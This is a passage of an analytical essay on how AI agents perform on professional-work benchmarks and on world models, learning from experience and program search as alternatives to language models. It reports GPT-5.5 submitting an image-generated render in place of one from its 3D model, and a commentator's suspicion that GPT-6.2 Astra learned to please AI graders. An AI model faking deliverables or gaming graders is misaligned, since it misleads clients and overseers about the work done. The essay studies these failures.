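Better harnesses account for some of the rise. In 2025, agents spent $2.34 per project on average, and one harness stopped them after an hour by default. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The new harness arrived with new models, so the scores don't separate the two effects. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly the same advantages as Fable 5 in July and scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, so the model mattered too.

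### One apartment, about thirty files

Agents do best at making sounds, logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding and organising data, according to Scale AI's list in Welingelichte Kringen. They struggle most with projects in which many files have to fit together.

One such project was an apartment redesign, for which Mazeika and colleagues print what appears to be the full brief. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and some extra measurements, and wanted a clean tracing of the plan, three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts. Each bathroom design needed at least three realistic pictures (renders), including one from above, plus a materials board and an editable 3D model. The freelancer also had to pick one furniture layout and draw further plans for its ceiling and lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet installation. Together, these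 come to roughly thirty files.

Many of these requirements depend on one another. The original plan is metric, but the furniture layouts have to use feet and inches. The brief mentions a door between the living room and the veranda that appears in one of the measurement images. An agent that missed this door would get the tracing wrong and might put a sofa across the doorway in all six layouts.

GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The picture should have come from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client might have liked the picture and then found that no other file contained that room. Newer AI models produced more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best of the three that the Center for AI Safety compared. The Center still judged that a client would not have accepted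 Fable 5's version as finished work.

In about 400 evaluations from 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another submission, a house looked different from one view to the next.

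Inconsistency was the least common defect, and it is the closest to what critics mean by weak synthesis. Its rarity is weak evidence against the critics, because evaluators stopped at the first critical flaw and couldn't compare a file with one that was missing or wouldn't open. As agents get better at delivering complete sets of files, inconsistencies should make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

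### Whole projects and partial credit

A client may not pay for a nearly finished design they can't use, but it is still better than nothing. Some tests therefore give partial credit, and their scores look very different from those of tests that don't.

Suppose a project has 30 requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, it scores 90% on average. If it has to meet all 30, it succeeds only 0.9^30 ≈ 4% of the time. Similarly, one failed checkpoint in DiscoBench ended the whole task. The Remote Labor Index is less strict, because a reasonable client overlooks small flaws.

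*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) can be scored by full passes or by partial credit. More than 250 industry experts helped build its tasks, which cover 55 fields and have verifiable results. In June, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. The results OpenAI published in November use partial credit. Epoch AI also gives partial credit when it tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, counts how often a model meets every criterion on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents. The table also includes a legal test with detailed briefs, from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

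| Test | What earns credit | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | A full pass | Below 1% on average (June) | The test's creators |
| Agents' Last Exam | Partial success | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, the developer |
| Epoch AI's own work | Share of a marking scheme | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both 65% | The test's creators |
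| GDP.pdf | Every criterion | GPT-6 Astra 31%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27% | Independent testers |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal work) | Every requirement, with no serious factual error | GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, the developer |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A 65% score on Epoch's marking scheme doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the jobs.

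How a test is scored can also change which model looks better. In OpenAI's partial-credit results on Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra scored only 0.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 (they trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 5.2 and 5.5 points respectively). On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 finished almost twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 may be no better at meeting the average requirement but much better at completing a whole project. However, the two tests contain different work, and the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard had dropped nine of Fable 5.2's 122 tasks because a fallback model had done part of them.

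All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. If a project has 30 independent requirements, raising the success rate on each from 94.4% to 97.1% would raise the share of perfect projects from about 18% to 41%. That is roughly the improvement from Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index in October, to Fable 5.2. This calculation is only an illustration, but steady improvement seems common. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers who judged AI output on text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous gains and little sign of abrupt ones.

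Partial credit is more useful for diagnosis than a pass-or-fail score because it can distinguish an agent that stopped at the first file of a long job from one that got a single dimension wrong. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long computer tasks, therefore reports both the average credit and the share of tasks on which an agent earned at least 95% of the available credit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where a reward based only on the final outcome becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

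GDPval v2 is harder to interpret because OpenAI built it and uses it internally. It contains long assignments in consulting, finance and design. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and generated 22% fewer tokens. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that on the original GDPval, released in 2025, models seemed to do best when the brief, the data and the formatting rules were all provided. They did less well in occupations where workers must infer what a client wants but hasn't stated.

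Artificial Analysis has a separate adaptation of the original with a similar name, GDPval-AA v2. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, which on the usual Elo scale means Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons. OpenAI's result compares a different pair of models, so the two results don't conflict, but this one is a reason to want outside tests of professional work.

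The public tests leave out part of most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and another benchmark. They expected progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

### Errors over a hundred steps

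LeCun's argument about accumulating errors applies to the steps of a project as well as to tokens. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time.

Now suppose that the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors. An error survives only if it happens and the agent misses it. If e is the error rate, the chance of a lasting error at each step is e(1 − c), and the chance of completing n steps is

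P = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a 100-step project succeeds 90% of the time (0.999^100). Over 1,000 steps, the success rate is back to 37%. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore lets an agent do projects ten times as long with the same reliability, but the success rate still decays exponentially with the number of steps.

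A reliable final check also helps, because the agent can discard a failed attempt and start again. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 90% of the time. The agent must still recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a proof in Lean but hard for a client's bathroom project.

The assumption that errors are permanent fails most clearly in practice. In software development, an agent can run the program, see what breaks and fix it. The October scores from Scale Labs are consistent with this. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of long software tasks, and 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index. But the two benchmarks differ in more than how easily an agent can check its work. Companies also train their models heavily on code, and much of the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index is visual.

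Another assumption is that the error rate stays the same, but measurements by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, count against it. For its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Success fell as tasks got longer, as LeCun's argument predicts. But the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If each model has a constant chance of failure per minute of human work, doubling the horizon means halving that chance. So LeCun's formula describes fairly well how a given model's success declines with task length, but it doesn't set a limit on later models.

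On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time professionals spent on a project increased. If failure accumulated steadily with project length, a model that succeeded on 16% of ten-hour projects would succeed on only 0.16² = 2.6% of twenty-hour ones. The Center concluded that time horizons are a poor fit for such varied work.

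This is a rough test of the argument, because human hours are a poor measure of an AI system's steps. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety also mentions jobs that are quick for a professional but out of reach for AI, such as transcribing music. An agent that can't transcribe music will fail on both a short song and a symphony, so its errors aren't independent from one project to the next. A better test would keep the type of work the same and change only its length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does this and tracks how the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer.

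### Judging work and making it

An agent can repair only the errors it notices, so its results depend heavily on how well it judges its own work. Deciding whether a client would accept a finished design is a binary classification. If deep learning is much better at classification than at synthesis, a model should be better at judging designs than at producing them.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) argued nearly the opposite. It compared language and image models with people at producing content and at understanding it, for example by picking the right option or answering questions about what a model had produced. The models often matched or beat people at the first but fell short of them at the second. Because the comparison is with people, it doesn't mean that a model produced right answers more often than it recognised them. People usually understand far more than they can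 create (very few who can tell a good painting from a bad one could paint either), but the models of 2023 lacked that pattern.

Later results from games are mixed. GPT-4o was better at checking candidates in Twenty Questions than at listing them, while Llama 4 Scout was better at writing useful Battleship questions than at picking them out.

For professional work, the best evidence comes from an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built. The judge is an advanced AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set its threshold so that it approved about as much of the older models' work as people had, roughly 3%. They then gave it work by two newer models:

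| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If both figures cover all 240 projects, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's submissions and the judge accepted 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 that people accepted, at least 28 of the judge's approvals were wrong, so its verdicts were right at most 88% of the time. Rejecting every submission would have been right 94% of the time.

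The judge also became more lenient as the work improved. It wrongly approved at most about 3% of the older models' submissions, but at least 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable ones. The newer models' faults are probably harder to see, like the fake render in the apartment project, which a person would have found immediately by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to agents' poor use of professional software, which a proper evaluation requires.

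The judge was much better at comparing models than at assessing how good each one was. It ranked them in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

AI judges match human judges more closely on some other work. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's automatic grader for the original GDPval agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

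These results don't support a simple ranking of classification above synthesis. Before choosing between "accept" and "reject", the judge has to decide which files to open, what to measure and which pictures to compare with the 3D model. When an AI judge approves a fake render, it probably never looked for the evidence, which is a failure to ask the right questions.

A separate critic can help even if its judgement is imperfect. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a second agent inspected the work and demanded revisions. The diagnosis system MAI-DxO gave one of its five simulated doctors a similar job. Separating the roles may help because an agent that has just finished a design has little reason to look for faults in it, while the critic has no other task.

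A model trained with AI judges can learn to please the judge. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra, which he describes as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index shows how it could happen. If GPT-5.5 had been rewarded each time that judge approved its work, most of the rewards would have been for unacceptable work, and the training would have done little to discourage it from faking renders.

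Agents that use software better should find such faults more easily. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about twice as long per task. The same skill would help an agent build the 3D model properly in the first place.

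## World models, learning from experience and program search as replacements

Larger models, better harnesses and new training signals account for much of the progress in the cases so far. Some well-known researchers doubt that such changes will be enough and are building alternatives. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, their start-ups are mostly pursuing world models, which predict how a situation will change after an action, or agents that learn by trial and error instead of from human writing. Chollet proposes using a neural network to guide a search for short programs.

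### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Much of the detail in that frame is also unpredictable. Scientists avoid this problem by choosing descriptions that leave out what they can't predict. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. LeCun wants neural networks to find such descriptions themselves.

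His design for this is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large version that they built at Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. Each training step works like this:

1. The software hides some patches of a video clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into representations, which are lists of numbers.
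3. A predictor takes these representations, along with markers for the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the representations of the hidden patches.
4. A second network, the target encoder, produces the actual representations from the complete clip.
5. The training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual representations.

In symbols, the loss for the hidden patches is

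loss = |P(E(x), m) − T(y)|

where x is the visible part of the clip, m marks the hidden positions, y is the whole clip, and E, P and T are the encoder, predictor and target encoder. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences. If the prediction for a patch is (2, 5) and the target is (3, 3), the loss is 1 + 2 = 3.

The loss never compares pixels, so the encoder can leave out the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But it could also leave out everything, a failure researchers call collapse. If both encoders output (0, 0) for every patch of every clip, the predictor could always predict (0, 0), and the loss would be zero even though the network had learned nothing about the world.

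Assran and colleagues guard against collapse by never adjusting the target encoder directly to reduce the loss, because that would reward targets that are easy to predict. Instead, the target encoder's parameters slowly follow the main encoder's, moving a small fraction of the way toward them after every step. This makes collapse unlikely in practice but doesn't rule it out, because a collapsed network would still have a loss of zero. Some newer JEPAs add a penalty that pushes the representations of different inputs apart, so identical representations no longer give the lowest loss.

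JEPA is a level 3 change, since it has a new objective but stays within deep learning.

### Planning towards a photograph

V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a video, but it had learned nothing about the effects of a robot's own actions. To make an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The predictor estimates the next representation from the current one and an action. Each action is seven numbers that describe the changes in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

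A person specifies the goal with a photograph. To choose each movement, the software does the following:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal photograph.
2. It draws 800 possible actions at random, and the predictor estimates the outcome of each.
3. It measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal, keeps the closest and draws new actions around them.
4. After ten rounds, it carries out the resulting action, takes a new image and starts again.

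Suppose the goal's representation is (4, 1). If one action's predicted outcome is (3, 1), its distance from the goal is 1. If another's is (1, 3), its distance is 3 + 2 = 5, so the software chooses the first action. The real representation of a frame has about 360,000 numbers.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations and outputs actions without planning. They trained Octo on the same collection of robot videos used to train V-JEPA 2-AC. Each success rate below averages ten trials in each lab.

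| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Oddly, V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one. The small number of trials may explain some of this, but the model also had more help with the longer task. For picking and placing, people supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The software switched to the second photograph after four steps and to the third after ten more. People had therefore already divided the task into stages, which is much of what synthesis involves.

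The second baseline was Cosmos, a model from NVIDIA that generates video. In one lab, Cosmos reached target positions 80% of the time but never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, or about 150 times less computing time per candidate. This supports LeCun's view that generating every pixel is wasteful for planning. The success rates are weaker evidence about which model predicts better, because Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from.

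Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well. They acknowledge that errors build up when the predictor takes its own predictions as input, the same problem LeCun complains about in language models. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and co-founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. Investors put $1.03 billion into it, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company wants to build systems that understand the real world, have lasting memory, can plan, and are controllable and safe. In September 2026, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still at the research stage and had no product announcements planned, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales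 mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. That month, LeCun told students in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reported.

The company's most substantial result so far addresses long plans. LeCun proposed a hierarchy of JEPAs in 2022, but *VJEPA* (2026) points out that his proposal lacked a concrete training method. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. Each level has its own representations, and one step at a higher level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below.

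In one test, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to cross a maze. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. That level plans in finer steps and passes down its own target, until the bottom level chooses the leg movements. Zhang and colleagues found that the higher levels kept the ant's position but lost most of the detail about its legs, although the training had not specified which of these mattered. Leg positions change too fast to predict far ahead, so training did not push the higher levels to keep them.

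A single-level model reached the goal 18% of the time, while a three-level H-JEPA reached it 73% of the time and used less computation for planning. A hierarchy with the same time steps but only one kind of representation did a little more than half as well as the three-level H-JEPA, so dividing the plan into stages and using more abstract representations both helped. But three levels did poorly on a task that required pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

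Keeping whatever is predictable caused a problem with videos of real robots. The room, lighting and objects change from one clip to the next but stay much the same within a clip, so the background is easy to predict, while the arm's movement is not. Without a correction, the encoder kept the background and discarded the arm, and the plans were no better than leaving the arm still. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a second training task, inferring from two successive representations the action that came between them. The researchers therefore had to build in a preference for what matters to the task, which is evidently not the same as what is predictable.

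Zhang and colleagues scored the real-robot plans only by comparing them with the paths human operators had taken. They did not run the plans on a robot, and they name that as the next step.

Planning with these models also takes a lot of search. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 candidate action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces these rounds with a single pass that proposes good candidates. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one model to propose actions and predict their results. Compared with earlier JEPAs, this raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2%, still less than half, on long tasks. It also planned 32.3 times faster.

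The largest JEPA predictor comes from Meta, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts it among AMI's work. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to eight billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. As computing power increased, prediction error fell along a regular curve and planning succeeded more often. In object-handling tasks, models with at least two billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. LeCun's alternative therefore benefits from scaling, a level 1 change, much as language models do. RoboJEPA also needs only a photograph of the final result as its goal. People no longer have to supply photographs of the intermediate steps, which removes one of the main reservations about the V-JEPA 2 experiments.

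Other laboratories are pursuing world models that, unlike JEPA, generate pixels. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for huge generative models that simulate the world. PAN 2, a model from Abu Dhabi, predicts a change in an internal representation and then turns the result into video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Generating video takes more computing, but it makes the prediction easier to check against what happens.

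### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human writing can take AI only so far, because it contains only what people already know. They propose that agents instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years rather than in short conversations, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world.

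Companies already use reinforcement learning on language models, but mostly in a narrower form. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. This rewards answers for looking good. A person can rate a cake recipe by reading it, but Silver and Sutton want the reward to come from baking the cake and tasting it. The difference matters for research ideas too, since the AI proposals that reviewers liked in 2024 lost much of their appeal once researchers had carried them out.

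The gap is much smaller for code and mathematics. Programs can be tested by running them and proofs can be checked, and leading laboratories train models on the results. Beyond this, Silver and Sutton mainly want agents to keep learning continuously. Developers still choose the training tasks, and a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, although an agent's harness may store notes about useful things it discovers.

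A longer stream of experience could also teach an agent to ask questions whose benefits come later. Suppose an assistant can spend three minutes asking a client how reports should look, and the answer would save half a minute on every later report. Asking adds a net two and a half minutes if training covers only one report, but saves a net two minutes over ten.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, can pass the credit back to the question. The agent estimates the value V of its situation, meaning the total reward it expects from then on. After each action it calculates

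δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is the immediate reward. (The usual version also discounts later rewards slightly.) Training makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. With ten reports ahead, the assistant expects to waste five minutes, so V(before) is −5. Asking costs three minutes and removes the waste, so δ = −3 + 0 − (−5) = +2. With only one report ahead, δ = −3 + 0 − (−0.5) = −2.5, and the same method teaches the assistant not to ask.

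So an agent could learn what is worth finding out without anyone labelling good questions. But it has to ask a helpful question occasionally before it can learn that asking is useful. Random exploration would almost never produce a sensible sentence about report layouts, so the agent would probably start from a language model trained on human text. The experiment that improved a small Qwen model by rewarding its questions started from such a model. The reward depended only on whether each answer revealed something hidden, so the experiment is evidence for the general approach but not for learning over months.

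The best demonstrations of learning from experience alone come from games. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without copying human games. It could easily play millions of games, each with fixed rules and a clear winner. Outside games, experience is slower and mistakes can do harm. Transformer's writer learned enough to pass a Florida driving test in 50 hours of supervised driving, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The gap is enormous, even though the person had already spent years learning about roads and objects. An agent that needed even a hundredth as much practice as Waymo's system could not learn medicine by trying treatments on patients.

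Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and raised $1.1 billion to build a "superlearner" that acquires skills without human data, according to PulseAugur's *advanced machine intelligence*. This is a plan, and judging it would require results from open-ended work rather than another board game.

Some versions of this would be a larger change than others. Giving a language model a reward based on real results is level 2. A network that keeps changing its parameters as it works, or that learns without any human text, would be closer to level 3.

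### Searching for short programs

Chollet's proposal concerns the kind of thing a system learns. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* distinguishes comparing things by overall similarity, as when someone recognises a beetle because it resembles others, from comparing them by exact structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code perform the same steps. Chollet thinks deep learning is good at the first and very poor at the second, which he considers essential to reasoning and planning.

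Program search deals with exact structure directly. Instead of adjusting millions of parameters, the system tries combinations of simple operations until one reproduces all the examples. Here is a small grid puzzle, in which 0 is an empty cell, 1 is red and 2 is blue:

```
First example       Second example

1 0      0 2        0 0      0 0
0 0  →   0 0        1 0  →   0 2
```

Suppose the available operations include mirroring the grid from left to right, rotating it a quarter-turn clockwise, and turning red into blue. Two short programs fit the first example. One mirrors the grid and the other rotates it, and both then turn red into blue. In the second example, rotation would move the coloured cell to the top left, which is wrong. Only the mirroring program fits both examples, and it will work on a grid of any size. A neural network trained from scratch on two examples would have very little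 to learn from.

Program search is difficult because there are far too many possible programs to try. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10^20 programs of ten steps. Chollet therefore wants a neural network to suggest promising operations, much as a programmer considers only a few approaches. If the network narrowed each step to three options, there would be 59,049 programs, which a computer could check quickly. But the search would fail if the right operation were missing from the three at any step. Chollet would also store useful pieces of code in a shared library for systems to reuse.

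He describes program search as a complement to deep learning, not a replacement. Program search still belongs at level 4, because the solution is a program found by search, and the network only guides that search.

Chollet's main evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, his original set of grid puzzles. Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up basic language models about 50,000-fold, but their scores rose only from zero to around 10%. The best entries in the 2024 competition all searched for solutions or retrained the network during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000.

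These results show that extra work at test time made a large difference. They are weaker evidence for program search specifically, because Chollet's category also includes searching through chains of reasoning in natural language and adjusting parameters on the examples. A level 2 change to a language model was enough to produce the jump.

Later results count against some of his other claims. He wrote that language models could not recombine what they had learned into new programs for an unfamiliar situation, but GPT-6 Astra has since written its own programs to find routes and predict patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 maze. He also warned that program search could produce only very short programs, but language models now write large pieces of software.

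Chollet could reasonably answer that such agents partly follow his advice. A coding agent proposes a program, runs it, examines the errors and revises it. This is a search through programs guided by a neural network, although it tries a few well-chosen programs instead of thousands. Leading laboratories have therefore adopted an important part of his proposal without building the separate search engine he expected. The 2024 results can't settle whether that engine is still needed. Researchers would have to compare the two approaches on the same new problems with the same amount of computing.

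### A mug in one of two cupboards

The proposals differ most clearly when information is missing. Suppose a household robot has to put a mug on the table, and the mug is in one of two closed cupboards.

V-JEPA 2-AC would do badly here unless it got lucky. Its predictor gives a single outcome for each action, so it can't represent an even chance that the mug is behind a door. Its planner also scores actions only by how close they bring the scene to the goal photograph, so it gives no value to opening a door just to look. RoboJEPA's predictor has the same limitation. A world model that gave probabilities could be used to calculate expected information gain, and *VJEPA* develops a probabilistic version of the architecture. LeCun has also described how a scientist could use a world model to run virtual experiments and then check the predictions in reality, but somebody would still have to decide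 which experiment was worth running.

An agent that had learned from experience might open the doors because this had been rewarded in other kitchens. It would not need a list of possibilities or a formula for choosing between them. Whether the habit would carry over to opening a locked filing cabinet, or to asking the mug's owner, would depend on how varied its experience had been.

Program search offers the most explicit method for choosing what to ask or test. If one candidate program puts the mug on the left and another puts it on the right, the system should choose an action for which they predict different results, such as opening the left door. In the grid puzzle, a system that could choose its next test after the first example should ask about a red cell at the bottom left, because the two remaining programs disagree there. The Battleship software chose its questions this way. But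 as in Twenty Questions, somebody or something has to propose the right possibility first. In a real kitchen, another system would also have to turn camera images into symbols before the search could begin.

The alternatives have synthesised much smaller things than language models have. A JEPA planner can put together a series of movements that ends in the intended scene, and program search can find a short program that fits every example exactly. Both are far smaller than a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture or an apartment redesign with thirty files. But robot control is a fairer test of JEPA than proofs or documents, because LeCun designed it for continuous, noisy data, and the ability to write a long proof doesn't show that a model can pick up a cup. The robot experiments compared JEPA with Octo and a video generator, not with the strongest language models of late 2026.

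The approaches could also work together. A world model would let an agent try actions in simulation before risking them in reality, which could greatly reduce the experience it needs. Transformer notes that this has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks.

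## Arguments over whether scaling is enough

The case for building replacements for current methods is strongest if those methods will stall before reaching general intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, partly because they use "scaling" to mean different things.

### An age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as the first age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling.

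His argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. More data and computing power reliably improve the result, but the supply of text is finite. Companies have already scaled pretraining so far that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do. He thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people.

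Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other does very well after 100. He and Patel expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Companies train them on every contest problem they can find, plus variations, so it isn't surprising if the skill doesn't carry over to other programming work.

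Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, because they learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than a model needs. He accepts that evolution prepared people to learn sight and movement quickly, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

Even if Sutskever is right, a model that learns slowly can still learn the job. It needs its 10,000 hours of practice only once, and a company can then run as many copies as it likes, whereas every human programmer starts from the beginning. Poor generalisation matters most when a task is too new or too rare for anyone to supply the practice. GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people needed. This shows that current methods can produce a quick learner in at least one kind of new situation, but it doesn't refute Sutskever, because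 the model had far more training beforehand than any human player.

Within days of the interview, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He has ideas about what is missing but won't discuss them publicly, so this part of his view is hard to test.

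### One or two breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is between Sutskever and those who expect scaling to be enough. In January 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates were learning that continues after release, better memory, more efficient use of long contexts, and better long-term planning. He rejected LeCun's view that large general-purpose models are a dead end. He was certain they would be a key component of AGI, and thought the only open question was whether they would be the only one.

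Some of these gaps may not need a breakthrough. Hassabis wanted models to store only the important things. Compaction, the harness setting that helped OpenAI's models in ARC-AGI-3, already does something like this. But it doesn't provide the continual learning he had in mind, because the model's parameters stay the same.

Hassabis also said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and that the systems of the time were far from being able to come up with one. The proofs of autumn 2026 are consistent with this, because people had stated all the famous conjectures that AI proved.

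Sceptics often cite a survey in a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely scaling up current AI approaches was to achieve AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to The Decoder, 67% of the 475 participants worked in academia and 53% were in North America. Teun van der Weij's *Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that 19% worked at companies.

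For a random sample of 475 people, the margin of error on 76% would be about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the majority. A bigger concern is that far more academics answered than researchers at companies that have spent billions on scaling. Academics can rarely afford to train the largest models and may favour research that doesn't require it, while the company researchers have the opposite incentive.

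The question's wording also makes the result hard to interpret. It covered all current approaches, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "scaling up" included, so someone who expected AGI to come from a transformer with a new training signal could reasonably have answered either way. AAAI published the report in March 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length were only a few months old.

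### A poor record of predicting limits

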